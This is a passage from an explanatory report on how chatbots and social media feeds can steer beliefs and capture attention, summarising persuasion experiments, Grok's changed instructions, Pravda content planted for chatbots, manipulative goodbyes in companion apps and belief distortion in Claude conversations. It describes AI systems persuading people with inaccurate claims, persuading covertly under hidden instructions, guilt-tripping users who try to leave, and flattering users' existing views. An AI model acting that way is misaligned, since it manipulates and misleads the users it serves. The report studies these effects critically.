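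In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) replicated the result and tried to find out what causes it, in two experiments with 2,193 Americans. Participants described a conspiracy theory they found convincing and explained why. They rated their belief in it from 0 to 100 before and after talking to the chatbot. In the first experiment, the researchers changed one feature of the conversation at a time.

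| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief |
|---|---|
| Standard, with reasons and evidence | 10.9 points |
| Chatbot instructed to inform, not persuade | 11.6 points |
| Replies about half as long | 13.8 points |
| Participants told that the chatbot would try to change their minds | 9.1 points |
| Conversation presented as a debate | 11.9 points |
| Chatbot instructed to persuade without facts or arguments | 3.8 points |

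Removing the facts was the only change that made a clear difference, but the experiment could not reliably detect differences of less than about six or seven points between versions.

The second experiment used GPT-5.2 and added a control group that talked about something unrelated. Belief fell by 14.6 points after the standard conversation and by 1.4 points in the control group. Among people who started above the midpoint of the scale, 23.1% ended below it, compared with 1.5% in the control group. A single tailored message, with no conversation, lowered belief by 11.8 points. When the researchers pooled this experiment with the two from 2024, the effect was larger among people who trusted AI more, but it was still about 10.7 points among those with low trust.

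A typical conversation weakened participants' belief in their theory, but most still leaned towards it afterwards. The results still fit well with those of Rathje and colleagues, because in both sets of experiments most of the effect came from facts. People became less convinced of a belief when the chatbot used facts against it, and more convinced when the chatbot selected facts in its favour.

The debunking chatbot had instructions to argue against the user, and participants were paid to talk to it. People who can choose may not pick such a chatbot, since Rathje and colleagues' participants consistently chose agreeable chatbots over disagreeable ones. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026), a study of Reddit discussions, found that some users test for flattery by asking the same question in different ways or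 comparing chatbots. Others, especially people who are isolated or coping with trauma, seek out affirmation.

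## How far can a controller deliberately steer beliefs?

An agreeable chatbot strengthens whatever its user already thinks, so it would push the woman with the parking question and her neighbour in opposite directions. A controller with a stake in the parking charge would want to move them both the same way. Experiments show that a chatbot can do this when people set out to discuss the subject with it, but the effect is very small when it inserts the same message into everyday use.

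### The means of control

What a controller can do depends on its access to the system. The table starts with the deepest access.

| Means | Who can use it | What users can see | Evidence of effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective and ranking weights | The owner, or a state that can compel the owner | The resulting feed, and sometimes published weights | Small shifts in opinion in the trial on X, larger ones in simulations |
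| Training data and rewards | The developer | Nothing directly | Training for persuasion made chatbots more persuasive in experiments |
| Hidden instructions | The developer and operators | Usually nothing | Large in conversations about the chosen subject, very small in ordinary use |
| Paid placement | Advertisers, with the owner's consent | A label, if there is one | People often miss unlabelled adverts in chatbot replies |
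| Planted content | Anyone who can publish online | The source, if the chatbot cites it | Chatbots sometimes repeat it, with little evidence on what readers then believe |

Users can see less of the steering when the controller has deeper access to the chatbot. If a chatbot cites a planted web page, a user can check who published it, but a change in training leaves her nothing to check. She can't read a hidden instruction, though anyone who asked the same question before and after it was added could notice a different answer.

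### What makes a chatbot persuasive

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) instructed 19 language models to argue for positions on 707 political issues in more than 91,000 conversations with British adults. They report 76,977 participants in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, but a summary of the version published in *Science*, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, gives 42,357, probably because some people took part more than once.

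Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after talking to a chatbot for about nine minutes. They ended up 9.4 points closer to the chatbot's position, on average, than people who had no such conversation. Talking to GPT-4o moved people 41% more than reading a 200-word message it had written.

| Change | Extra shift in opinion |
|---|---|
| A newer version of GPT-4o, compared with an older one of about the same size | 3.5 points |
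| A second model that picks the most persuasive of several replies (open models only) | 2.3 points |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 points |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 points |
| Personalisation | 0.4 points |

Personalisation, which many people fear most, had the smallest effect. The researchers gave some models the participant's opinion and the reasons for it, and trained others on details such as age, gender and party. No method added more than one point. They did not test what a chatbot could do with months of someone's private conversations, which the owner of a popular chatbot may hold.

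Selecting the most persuasive reply made a small open model, of a kind that can run on a laptop, at least as persuasive as the older version of GPT-4o. A controller therefore does not need a leading laboratory's resources. The difference in persuasiveness between the two versions of GPT-4o came from OpenAI's later training, which suggests that a company can make its chatbot more persuasive without intending to.

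The chatbots persuaded people mainly by making many factual claims, and the methods that produced more claims often made them less accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers estimate that the most persuasive combination of settings would move people by 15.9 points, or 26.5 points if they disagreed at the start. About 30% of the chatbot's claims under those settings would be inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

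The falsehoods were probably a by-product, because a model told to invent information was no more persuasive. David Rand, a senior author of the study, suspects that chatbots pressed for more and more facts run out of true ones. He also warns that accurate claims can mislead by omission. The car park company's chatbot could probably achieve most of the possible persuasion by telling the woman only true things about struggling shops.

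### Voters in three countries

In a 2025 *Nature* paper, Lin and colleagues used similar conversations to change how people felt about candidates in national elections. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) gives the results on a 100-point scale.

| Election | Participants | Shift among voters who favoured the opponent |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | More than 2,300 | 3.9 points towards Kamala Harris, 1.5 towards Donald Trump |
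| Canada, 2025 | 1,530 | About 10 points |
| Poland, 2025 | 2,118 | About 10 points |

The shift towards Harris was about four times as large as the effect of traditional adverts that researchers had tested in the two previous presidential elections. Americans may have moved less than Canadians and Poles because they already knew a lot about both candidates. In all three countries, the chatbots that supported right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims.

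All participants knew that they were talking to an AI. Vargiu and Nai (2025) report in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that about a third of the American effect remained a month later. In the British experiments, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect lasted that long.

### Chatbots against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared chatbots with skilled human persuaders, using 18,978 conversations. The human persuaders could win bonuses of up to £1,000.

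| Persuader | Shift in opinion |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 points |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI, average of the first two studies | 13.9 points |

The chatbots' advantage seems to come from volume. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited a chatbot to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters.

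Chatbots also raised more money than human canvassers. Participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had previously raised funds for the charity increased the average gift by about 7 pence, and the chatbot increased it by about 21 pence.

Most of the effect on opinions had disappeared when the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later. The chatbots' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A 1.9-point shift is still notable so long after one conversation, but a controller who wanted to win a vote would have to time the conversation well or repeat it.

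Participants were poor at spotting falsehoods. Those who heard a larger share of inaccurate claims were hardly more likely to think their partner had made things up.

### Biased search results

In the experiments described so far, the chatbot argued openly, but a controller can also influence people without appearing to argue, for example by changing the order of search results. Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson tested this in *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME) and its possible impact* (2015) and reported that biased rankings could shift undecided voters' preferences by 20% or more.

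A later study, *The "multiple exposure effect" (MEE)*, defines the measure behind that figure as the percentage increase in the number of people who intend to vote for the favoured candidate. If 50 out of 100 people leaned towards a candidate before they searched, a 20% increase would bring that to 60, a gain of ten percentage points, not 20.

The experiments also made it unusually easy for biased results to sway participants. In the early ones, according to Reason, participants spent up to 15 minutes researching a foreign election they knew nothing about. They had little knowledge with which to judge the results on the screen. Epstein has nevertheless used such findings to estimate that technology platforms acting together could have shifted 15 million votes to Joe Biden in 2020. Newspapers quoted the headline findings widely, as Zweig notes in *Watching the watchers*.

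The cause of the effect is also uncertain. Draws, Tintarev and colleagues (2021), in *This Is Not What We Ordered*, found that people seemed to adopt the majority view among the results they examined, and that the order in which they read them may not matter in itself. If so, ranking works by influencing what people read, as it did in the Reddit experiment.

Repetition may add to the effect. In the study of multiple exposures, which had 202 participants in its first experiment, the measure rose from 14.3% after one set of biased results to 22.6% after three.

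### Writing assistants with opinions

A writing assistant can influence people while they write down their own opinions. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote unaided, while others received suggestions from a version of GPT-3 that the researchers had set up to favour one side.

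After writing with an assistant slanted in favour of social media, 45% of participants said that social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written unaided. An assistant slanted against social media had a similar effect in the other direction, and the shifts were about 0.2 standard deviations. This is evidence that a slanted assistant could change opinions, but the researchers chose a strong slant and a question on which few people have fixed views, so it is not evidence that ordinary assistants do the same.

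*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, a larger study with 2,582 participants, also found that users' attitudes moved towards the position the assistant's suggestions favoured. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, the topics included the death penalty and voting rights for felons, and attitudes shifted by almost half a point on a five-point scale. Attitudes shifted even among people who accepted none of the suggestions, so reading an argument while forming one's own may be enough to change a person's view.

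### Does noticing the slant protect people?

Most people did not notice the slant. In the experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, only 10% of those who already agreed with the assistant and 30% of those who disagreed thought its suggestions were unbalanced. About three-quarters of participants in the later study called the suggestions reasonable and balanced. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) found that participants often treated chatbots with an undisclosed policy slant as neutral helpers, though some whose values clashed with the chatbot's moved away from its position.

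Noticing the bias did not reliably protect people either. *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?* describes an earlier experiment with more than 2,000 Americans in which the 8.6% who recognised that the search results were biased shifted further towards the favoured candidate than the others did. This does not show that awareness makes people easier to sway, because those who noticed may have read most closely. Randomly assigning people to receive a warning gives better evidence. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers who studied writing assistants, told Scientific American that warning people about the assistant's bias before or after the task made no difference.

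Specific warnings may work better than general ones, because someone who knows only that an assistant is biased still has to work out which sentences to discount. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), 488 people sought advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim. Some saw notices during the conversation that pointed out manipulative wording and explained what the chatbot might be trying to achieve. Their beliefs shifted 78% less than those of people who saw no notices.

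### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

In all these experiments, the researchers gave people a task on the chosen subject. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built a general assistant and recruited 3,160 registered voters from three US states, who had already used it for four weeks.

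For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version of the assistant told to argue against their opinion on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, but only when the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. The others used the ordinary assistant, and at the end some of them had one openly persuasive conversation on the same subject.

| | Eight weeks of covert arguments | One open conversation |
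|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitudes | 0.034 SD | 0.36 SD |
| Change in support for a payment of $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Typical number of words on basic income in a conversation | 54 | 212 |
| Increase in ratings of the chatbot as "trying to persuade" | 0.13 SD | 1.55 SD |

The covert version would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 51st, and the open conversation to about the 64th. The one-point change in support for the payment could be due to chance.

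This is partly because the subject seldom came up. The assistant raised it in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of participants never encountered it, even though the researchers had added features that encouraged people to discuss economic topics. But rarity is not the full explanation, because the estimated effect was still only 0.068 SD among those who received at least one argument because of the instruction. People whose habits gave the assistant more openings received more than twice as many arguments but showed no sign of a larger shift. Passing remarks seem to influence people much less than a conversation about the subject does.

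Users found the covert version slightly more biased and were 0.11 SD less inclined to continue with it. But they sent about as many messages as other users and trusted it as much, so the evidence that a company would lose customers is weak.

Basic income was a favourable topic for the persuader because few Americans have firm views on it. In other ways, the trial may understate what a determined company could do. The researchers kept the instruction restrained to avoid suspicion and did not train the model to persuade. Participants also knew they were in a study and might encounter persuasive material.

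### Changes to Grok's instructions

xAI's chatbot Grok, which answers questions on X, is the clearest public example of what hidden instructions can do. In May 2025, as Velez and colleagues recount, it began to insert claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. xAI said that someone had changed Grok's instructions without authorisation. It promised to publish the instructions from then on and to monitor the chatbot around the clock. Three months earlier, it had withdrawn an instruction to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation, and blamed an employee for it.

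In July, Grok posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. xAI apologised and traced the posts to an update that had been active for 16 hours. The new instructions were not to fear offending people, to match the tone of the post being answered and to "keep it engaging". According to the company, Grok had put being engaging ahead of its other values. If so, the posts were a side effect rather than deliberate steering.

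Other changes were harder to see. The New York Times put 41 political questions to successive versions of Grok and reported in September 2025 that, by 11 July, updates had moved its answers to the right on more than half of them. Grok's answer to a question about the greatest threat to Western civilisation was misinformation. Musk publicly called that answer idiotic and promised to fix it, and the next day the answer was low fertility rates.

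Users caught the South African claims quickly because they appeared where they were irrelevant. A gradual change in answers to political questions shows up only when someone asks the same questions repeatedly and keeps the replies. Neither kind of detection measures how much readers' beliefs changed.

### Control of TikTok's algorithm

The dispute over TikTok was about who should control its ranking system. American officials feared that China could make TikTok's owner, ByteDance, use the feed for propaganda, and Congress passed a law in 2024 to force a sale. The government told the courts that it had no specific intelligence that China had made TikTok manipulate content in the United States, and based its case on the risk that China could do so.

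In January 2026, a new joint venture took over the American service. The software company Oracle and the investment firms Silver Lake and MGX each hold 15%, and ByteDance kept just under 20%. The venture said it would retrain the recommendation algorithm on American users' data and keep it in Oracle's cloud.

Within days of TikTok's sale, users complained that the app was suppressing videos critical of the Trump administration. The company blamed a power cut at a data centre, and California's governor announced a review. To outsiders, deliberate suppression and a technical fault were both plausible, because either could make the same videos go missing. The sale meant users had to trust different owners, but it gave them no better way to check whether videos were being suppressed.

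### Planted content and influence operations

Outsiders can try to influence chatbots through the material the models learn from or look up. A Russian network of websites known as Pravda publishes millions of articles a year but has few human readers, so researchers suspected that the articles were meant for machines. In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in about a third of the company's tests.

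A study in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review* later that year found much lower rates. Chatbots repeated the disinformation in 5% of responses and referred to the network's sites in 8%, mainly on obscure questions that better sources had not covered. NewsGuard had based its questions on falsehoods the network was known to spread, and some of the questions were leading. The woman would probably be safe asking about parking charges in general, but less safe asking about a rumour that only one website had reported.

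Influence operations also use chatbots. In October 2026, OpenAI said it had banned accounts behind Russian and Iranian campaigns that combined ChatGPT with older methods. According to The Record, the Russian operators ran a front research centre in Latin America whose local staff apparently did not know who they worked for. The operators also used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents, and some of their claims spread far enough for officials to deny them. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists, whose names appeared on nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets. Their AI-written comments on social media seem to have attracted little attention.

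This is modest evidence of reach and includes no measure of belief. An official denial shows that a claim had become a nuisance, but doesn't show that people accepted it. OpenAI could also report only the campaigns it detected on its own service, and the most successful ones may be the hardest to detect.

### Advertising inside chatbots

Advertisers can pay for influence that others have to obtain covertly. When OpenAI introduced adverts in ChatGPT in early 2026, it placed them below the answers, labelled them and said they did not affect what the chatbot wrote. Users can discount these adverts as they would an advert beside a newspaper article.

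*GenAI Advertising*, by Tang and colleagues, tested adverts placed within a chatbot's replies on 179 people. Participants found the adverts hard to detect and rated unlabelled replies that contained them more highly. Once they learned about the adverts, they considered them manipulative. Keeping adverts separate from answers therefore matters a great deal, but users have to take the company's word that it does so, because an answer that favours a sponsor can look like honest advice.

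### How much of the effect survives outside experiments?

The effects in practice would probably be much smaller than those found in the persuasion experiments. Researchers paid people to spend about ten minutes on a political argument that most would never have started. In the last week of September 2026, only about 0.5% of American conversations with the chatbot Claude were about elections or voting, according to Anthropic data cited by Velez and colleagues. The people who do raise politics are probably the most engaged with it, and their opinions tend to be the hardest to change.

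Real campaigns also have opponents, whereas participants in the experiments usually heard only one side. If both sides use equally persuasive chatbots, much of their influence may cancel out. Any remaining effect fades over the months after the conversation.

These replies work best against a campaign that has to compete for attention, and are weaker against a company whose system people already use every day. Such a company can reach a voter when she asks a sincere question about a ballot measure. That conversation is closer to the open one in the trial by Velez and colleagues than to a passing remark, except that the voter does not know the chatbot is taking a side.

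Opposing messages may not cancel each other out either. Hackenburg and colleagues note that if rival campaigns depend on the same models, the suppliers can favour one side by deciding which positions their models will argue for. One campaign could then get less help than the other for the same price.

A controller can offset the fading of an effect by repeating the message or by holding it until shortly before a vote. The evidence on repetition is mixed. Repetition strengthened the effect of biased search results within one experiment, but weekly surveys in the eight-week trial showed no build-up. Feeds can also make an effect last by changing which accounts people follow, as on X, where people kept following the accounts that the ranking had introduced them to.

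Even a small shift could affect many people. If a chatbot used by 10 million voters shifted support for a ballot measure by one percentage point, as in the covert trial, that would be 100,000 people, although the trial's margin of error runs from 160,000 in the unintended direction to 370,000 in the intended one. The trial's chatbot also argued against each person's existing view, whereas a controller would push everyone the same way, including those who already agreed and had less room to move.

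Velez and colleagues argue that auditors could catch such an effort, because covert persuasion has to appear in what the chatbot writes. Auditors could ask it the same questions every week and look for changes, as The New York Times did with Grok. This argument is strong when the chatbot's instructions apply to every user. It is weaker when the chatbot adapts its answers to what it has stored about each user, and weaker still for a feed, where two people rarely see the same posts and auditors have no standard answer to compare.

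## What happens to users' attention and autonomy?

A feed may take up the woman's evening without ever changing her mind about the parking charge. Heavy use of a product does not prove that people benefit from it, because people eat, drink and scroll more than they mean to. Yet companies often treat time spent on a product as a sign of benefit.

### An impulsive self and a reflective self

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a platform to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips and refills it. The guest may love the chips, or may hope the host will take the bowl away.

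One model describes a user as having two selves. The reflective self knows what it wants from a visit, and its preferences count as the user's real ones. The impulsive self reacts only to the post in front of it. If a post tempts the impulsive self, the user goes on to the next post before the reflective self can decide whether to leave.

Suppose a post is worth v to the reflective self while it is still interested, and the time it takes would be worth W elsewhere. After each post, the reflective self wants to continue with probability q. Each post tempts the impulsive self with probability p. On average:

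posts read = 1 ÷ (1 − q) + p ÷ (1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W) ÷ (1 − q) − pW ÷ (1 − p)

In each formula, the first term covers the posts she wants to read, and the second covers those she reads after she has had enough. If her net benefit would be negative, she doesn't open the feed.

Say a post is worth 1.5 to the woman, her time is worth 1 and q is 0.9, so she wants ten posts on average. The table compares this feed with four alternatives.

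| Feed | Chance that a post tempts her | Posts read | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 10 | 5 |
| More useful, so that she wants 14 posts | 0% | 14 | 7 |
| More tempting | 80% | 14 | 1 |
| Most engaging | 83.3% | 15 | 0 |
| Too tempting | 85% | 0 | 0 |

The more useful feed and the more tempting one both raise her reading from 10 posts to 14, but the useful one makes her better off and the tempting one makes her worse off. A company that sees only how long she stays cannot tell which has happened. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the company can change only how tempting the posts are, the most engaging feed leaves her with no net benefit. Hébert and Zhong's platform also leaves its users with no net benefit, but it does so on purpose, whereas the company here may sincerely want to help her and misread her behaviour.

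Temptation is not always bad for her, because tempting posts may also be better. Suppose the value of a post rises by 0.4 times p. Her net benefit then climbs from 5 to 6 as p rises to 50%, and falls to zero only when p reaches about 90%, when she reads almost 19 posts. Engagement is therefore a good guide to her benefit only over the first part of that range.

The model assumes that a user can predict how much she will benefit from a visit, so she never opens a feed that would leave her worse off on average. It also assumes that today's use has no effect on tomorrow's. Neither assumption fits the experimental evidence on social media well.

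### How much use is unwanted?

Economists define addiction as a combination of habit formation, in which use today increases use later, and self-control problems, in which people plan to cut down but do not. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) describes a 2020 experiment that measured both in about 2,000 American adults. A phone app recorded participants' time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

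To measure habit formation, the researchers paid some participants $2.50 for each hour they cut from their app use over three weeks. These participants reduced their use by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. Six weeks after the payments ended, they were still using the apps 12 minutes a day less than the control group.

To measure self-control, the researchers let some participants set daily limits, after which the phone blocked the app. The feature was optional, but 89% used it, and the whole group's use fell by 22 minutes a day over 12 weeks. Participants were willing to pay an average of $4.20 to keep the feature for three weeks, which they would have no reason to do if they always stopped when they meant to.

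The researchers combined these results in an economic model and estimated that people would use social media 31% less, or 48 fewer minutes a day, if they had no self-control problems. Self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants but more than 100 minutes for 13%. About 42% did not want to change how much they used their phones.

The 31% estimate depends on the model as well as the measurements, and it counts web browsing as social media. The researchers recruited participants through Facebook adverts and guided them through setting limits, which probably made the limits more effective. The study also predates much of the growth of short videos. But adjusting the sample to match the American population increased the estimate.

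Participants also underestimated their future use of the apps. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song's original paper, *Digital Addiction* (2022), describes them as inattentive to habit formation and only partly aware of their self-control problems. Unlike Kleinberg and colleagues' user, such people could keep returning to a feed that makes them worse off.

Social media may still not make most of its users worse off overall. Allcott and colleagues put the cost of unwanted use at about $20 billion a year in the United States, while estimates of the total benefit to users range from $50 billion to more than $300 billion for a single platform. But such estimates depend on how researchers ask about value. Sunstein (2026) reports in *Social media, wasting time, and product traps* that people would pay far less to use a platform than they would demand to stop using it.

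### What happens when people stop?

The largest experiment on quitting social media took place before the 2020 US election, as part of Meta's collaboration with outside academics. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) covers 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. The researchers offered a random 27% of them $150 to deactivate their accounts for six weeks. The others received $25 to deactivate for only the first week.

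People who left Facebook for the full period improved by 0.060 standard deviations (SD) on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. The improvement for Instagram was 0.041 SD, which was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes they tested. For comparison, psychological treatments improve similar measures by about 0.27 SD on average.

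People who left Facebook spent most of the time they saved on other phone apps, and people who left Instagram spent all of it that way. The experiment therefore mainly compared one way of using a phone with another. If the woman gave up X for YouTube, she might feel slightly better but have no more free time in the evening.

Reviews that pool smaller experiments disagree:

- Burnell, Meter and colleagues (2025), in *The effects of social media restriction*, combined 32 articles covering 5,544 people and found that restricting use improved well-being by about 0.17 SD.
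- *Effect of Social Media Constraints on Mental Health*, which covers 35 studies and 7,160 people, found improvements of about 0.22 SD in symptoms of depression and 0.36 SD in well-being, though results varied widely between studies.
- *The effects of social media abstinence on affective well-being and life satisfaction* (2025) looked only at giving up social media completely. According to PsyPost's *Taking a break from social media does not improve mental health*, it found no significant effect on positive feelings, negative feelings or life satisfaction.

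The Meta experiment had almost five times as many participants as the larger of the two positive reviews, and its effects were several times smaller. Small studies tend to get published when they find an effect, which would inflate a pooled average. Participants also know whether they have quit, and may report feeling better because they expect to. A small benefit therefore seems more likely than a large one, although it could be larger for some groups. *Limiting social media to one hour a day reduces loneliness* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in which a daily limit helped young adults who already had symptoms of depression and anxiety.

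Many people fail to cut down on social media when researchers ask them to. The Association for Psychological Science's *For Young Adults, Limiting Social Media Use Doesn't Improve Well-Being* reports on four attempts to replicate an influential 2018 experiment. In the first three, participants were using social media for almost three hours a day and had to limit it, generally to 30 minutes. Only 10% of the 346 people in the limited groups who provided later data kept to the limit in even one week. In the fourth, researchers raised the limit to an hour and sent daily reminders, but more than half of the participants did not meet it on any of the 21 days. Well-being did not improve in any of the studies, but so few people cut down that the result is weak evidence about what would have happened if they had.

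These experiments also measure what happens when one person leaves social media while her friends stay. Felton (2026), in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, points out that critics of social media mostly worry about what happened when nearly all teenagers joined. Someone who quits alone may miss invitations and jokes, which could hide a benefit she would get if everyone left.

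### Time spent and the ability to concentrate

The time someone spends on a feed shows where her attention goes, but it doesn't measure how well she can concentrate when she tries. Someone can spend three hours a day on a feed and still be able to read a long book.

News reports often confuse the two. Gloria Mark, who studies how people use digital devices, found that people stayed on one screen for an average of 2.5 minutes in 2003, 75 seconds in 2012 and 47 seconds between 2014 and 2016. NBC Palm Springs' *Smartphones and Social Media May Be Shrinking Our Attention Spans* (2026) presents these figures as a decline in attention spans. They measure how often people switch, though, and an office worker may switch because more messages arrive. The most recent of them also predate TikTok's spread outside China, so they are not evidence about short videos. An even more popular claim, that human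 attention has shrunk to eight seconds and is now shorter than a goldfish's, is "almost certainly meaningless" according to Edutopia's *Are Student Attention Spans Really Shrinking?*

*Feeds, feelings, and focus* (2025), the main review of short videos, combined 71 studies of 98,299 people, according to FoundMyFitness. FoundMyFitness reports that the review found heavier users did worse on cognitive measures, most clearly on attention and impulse control, but found no reliable link between use and reasoning. The correlation with attention was about −0.38, so video use is associated with roughly 14% of the variation in attention.

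Most of this evidence cannot show what causes what. esanum's *TikTok and Co* notes that many of the studies measured video use and attention at a single point in time, so people who already find it hard to concentrate may simply watch more short videos. Reason (2025) objected that the results on cognition came from 14 Chinese studies, not from all 71. If a study measures use with an addiction questionnaire, a link with poor impulse control is partly built in, because such questionnaires ask about loss of control. How long people watch may not be what matters. In *Association of Short-Form Video Use With Attention Control and Sleep Quality*, a survey of medical students, attention control was lower among those who watched more often, but had no significant link with how long they watched.

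A few experiments can test cause and effect, but they measure something narrower. In *Short-Form Videos Degrade Our Capacity to Retain Intentions*, Chiossi, Haliburton and colleagues (2023) gave 60 people a task in which they had to remember to do something after an interruption. People who spent the interruption on TikTok did worse afterwards, while those who used Twitter or YouTube or did nothing showed no similar effect. *The Influence of Short-Video Usage on Prospective Memory* also reports an impairment in students after they watched short videos for 40 minutes. Neither study tested whether the impairment lasted beyond the minutes after watching.

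Studies that restrict people's phone use give better evidence on lasting effects. Castelo, Ward and colleagues (2025) blocked mobile internet on participants' phones for two weeks and found that the participants did better on a computer test of sustained attention. This suggests that phone habits can weaken attention and that the effect is at least partly reversible. But the block covered everything from feeds to email, so short videos may have contributed little to the effect.

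### Month-long trials of chatbots

Feeds use other people's posts to compete for attention, while a chatbot can also offer company. OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab studied how chatbot use affects people in a four-week randomised trial, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025). They asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day, and assigned each person one mode (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) and one type of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended).

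A companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), lists the outcomes: loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. People who used voice tended to be less lonely and less dependent than those who used text, but this advantage shrank among heavy users. Personal conversations were associated with slightly more loneliness but less dependence than open-ended ones.

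The most widely reported finding was that people who used ChatGPT more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. But the researchers did not assign the amount of use, so lonely people may have chosen to talk to it more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can compare voice with text but cannot show whether using ChatGPT made people lonelier than they would otherwise have been.

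Kirk, Summerfield and colleagues (2025) later ran a set of trials with 3,532 people, varying how strongly the chatbot sought a relationship with the user. A month of conversations had no detectable benefit for people's psychological and social health. Over that month, people enjoyed the relationship-seeking chatbots less but became more attached to them. The preferences of the reflective and impulsive selves in Kleinberg and colleagues' model could diverge in the same way.

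In a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, 33% said they had used AI as a companion, according to 404 Media's *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (November 2026).

### Apps that make it hard to say goodbye

A user who says goodbye clearly wants to leave, but some companion apps try to persuade her to stay. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), researchers had a language model play the user on six apps. After four replies from the companion, the model said something like "I think I'll log off now", and the researchers recorded the companion's response. They collected 200 responses from each app.

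When users said goodbye, about two in five companion chatbot responses used at least one of six manipulative tactics. Some chatbots implied that the user was hurting them by leaving, some pressed her with questions, and others ignored the goodbye. One app, designed to support well-being, used none of these tactics, so companion chatbots do not have to behave this way.

The researchers then tested such replies on about 3,300 American adults. People sent up to 14 times as many further messages after a manipulative goodbye as after an ordinary one, though the baseline was low because few people keep typing after an ordinary goodbye. They stayed out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment, and the tactics also made them more inclined to abandon the app. A company that tracked only messages per session would notice the extra messages immediately but wouldn't notice users leaving until much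 later.

The study does not show that companies designed the tactics. A model could have learned them from human conversations or from training that rewarded longer chats.

### Handing over judgement

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for a deeper loss of autonomy in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. They call people "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions do not fit their values.

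All three could happen to the woman with the parking question. A chatbot could convince her that every town with a parking charge lost its shops. It could state as fact that shopkeepers' incomes matter more than clean air, and she could adopt that view without asking herself whether she agrees. Or she could send the council a letter the chatbot wrote for her that doesn't express what she thinks.

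Someone's values are seldom clear from a transcript, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for such harm. Another model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated that potential in each conversation from none to severe.

| Finding | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs, for example by confirming a delusion | 0.076%, or about 1 in 1,300 |
| Severe potential to distort value judgements or actions | Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 for each |
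| Signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% |
| Signs that a user had taken an action out of line with their values | 0.018% |

Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1% of those about software. Chatbots distorted beliefs mainly by agreeing with what users already thought, and rarely by inventing facts. At the reported rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs.

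In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average, as did those in which users seemed to have adopted a false belief. Ratings were below average where people had acted against their values, often because they had come back to complain. One group had sent partners or relatives messages that Claude drafted and regretted it, with remarks like "it wasn't me".

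The rates are less certain than their decimal places make them look. Over 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of human ratings, but the scale has only four levels, and this measure counts "moderate" and "severe" as agreeing. Because severe cases are rare, even a few errors could distort their rate. If the model wrongly rated one ordinary conversation in 2,000 as severe, those errors would make up about two-thirds of the 0.076%. The analysis also misses harm, because it looks at each conversation separately and most people who regret taking advice never go back to say so. Sharma and colleagues accept that their figures are imprecise and warn that other companies' chatbots may differ.

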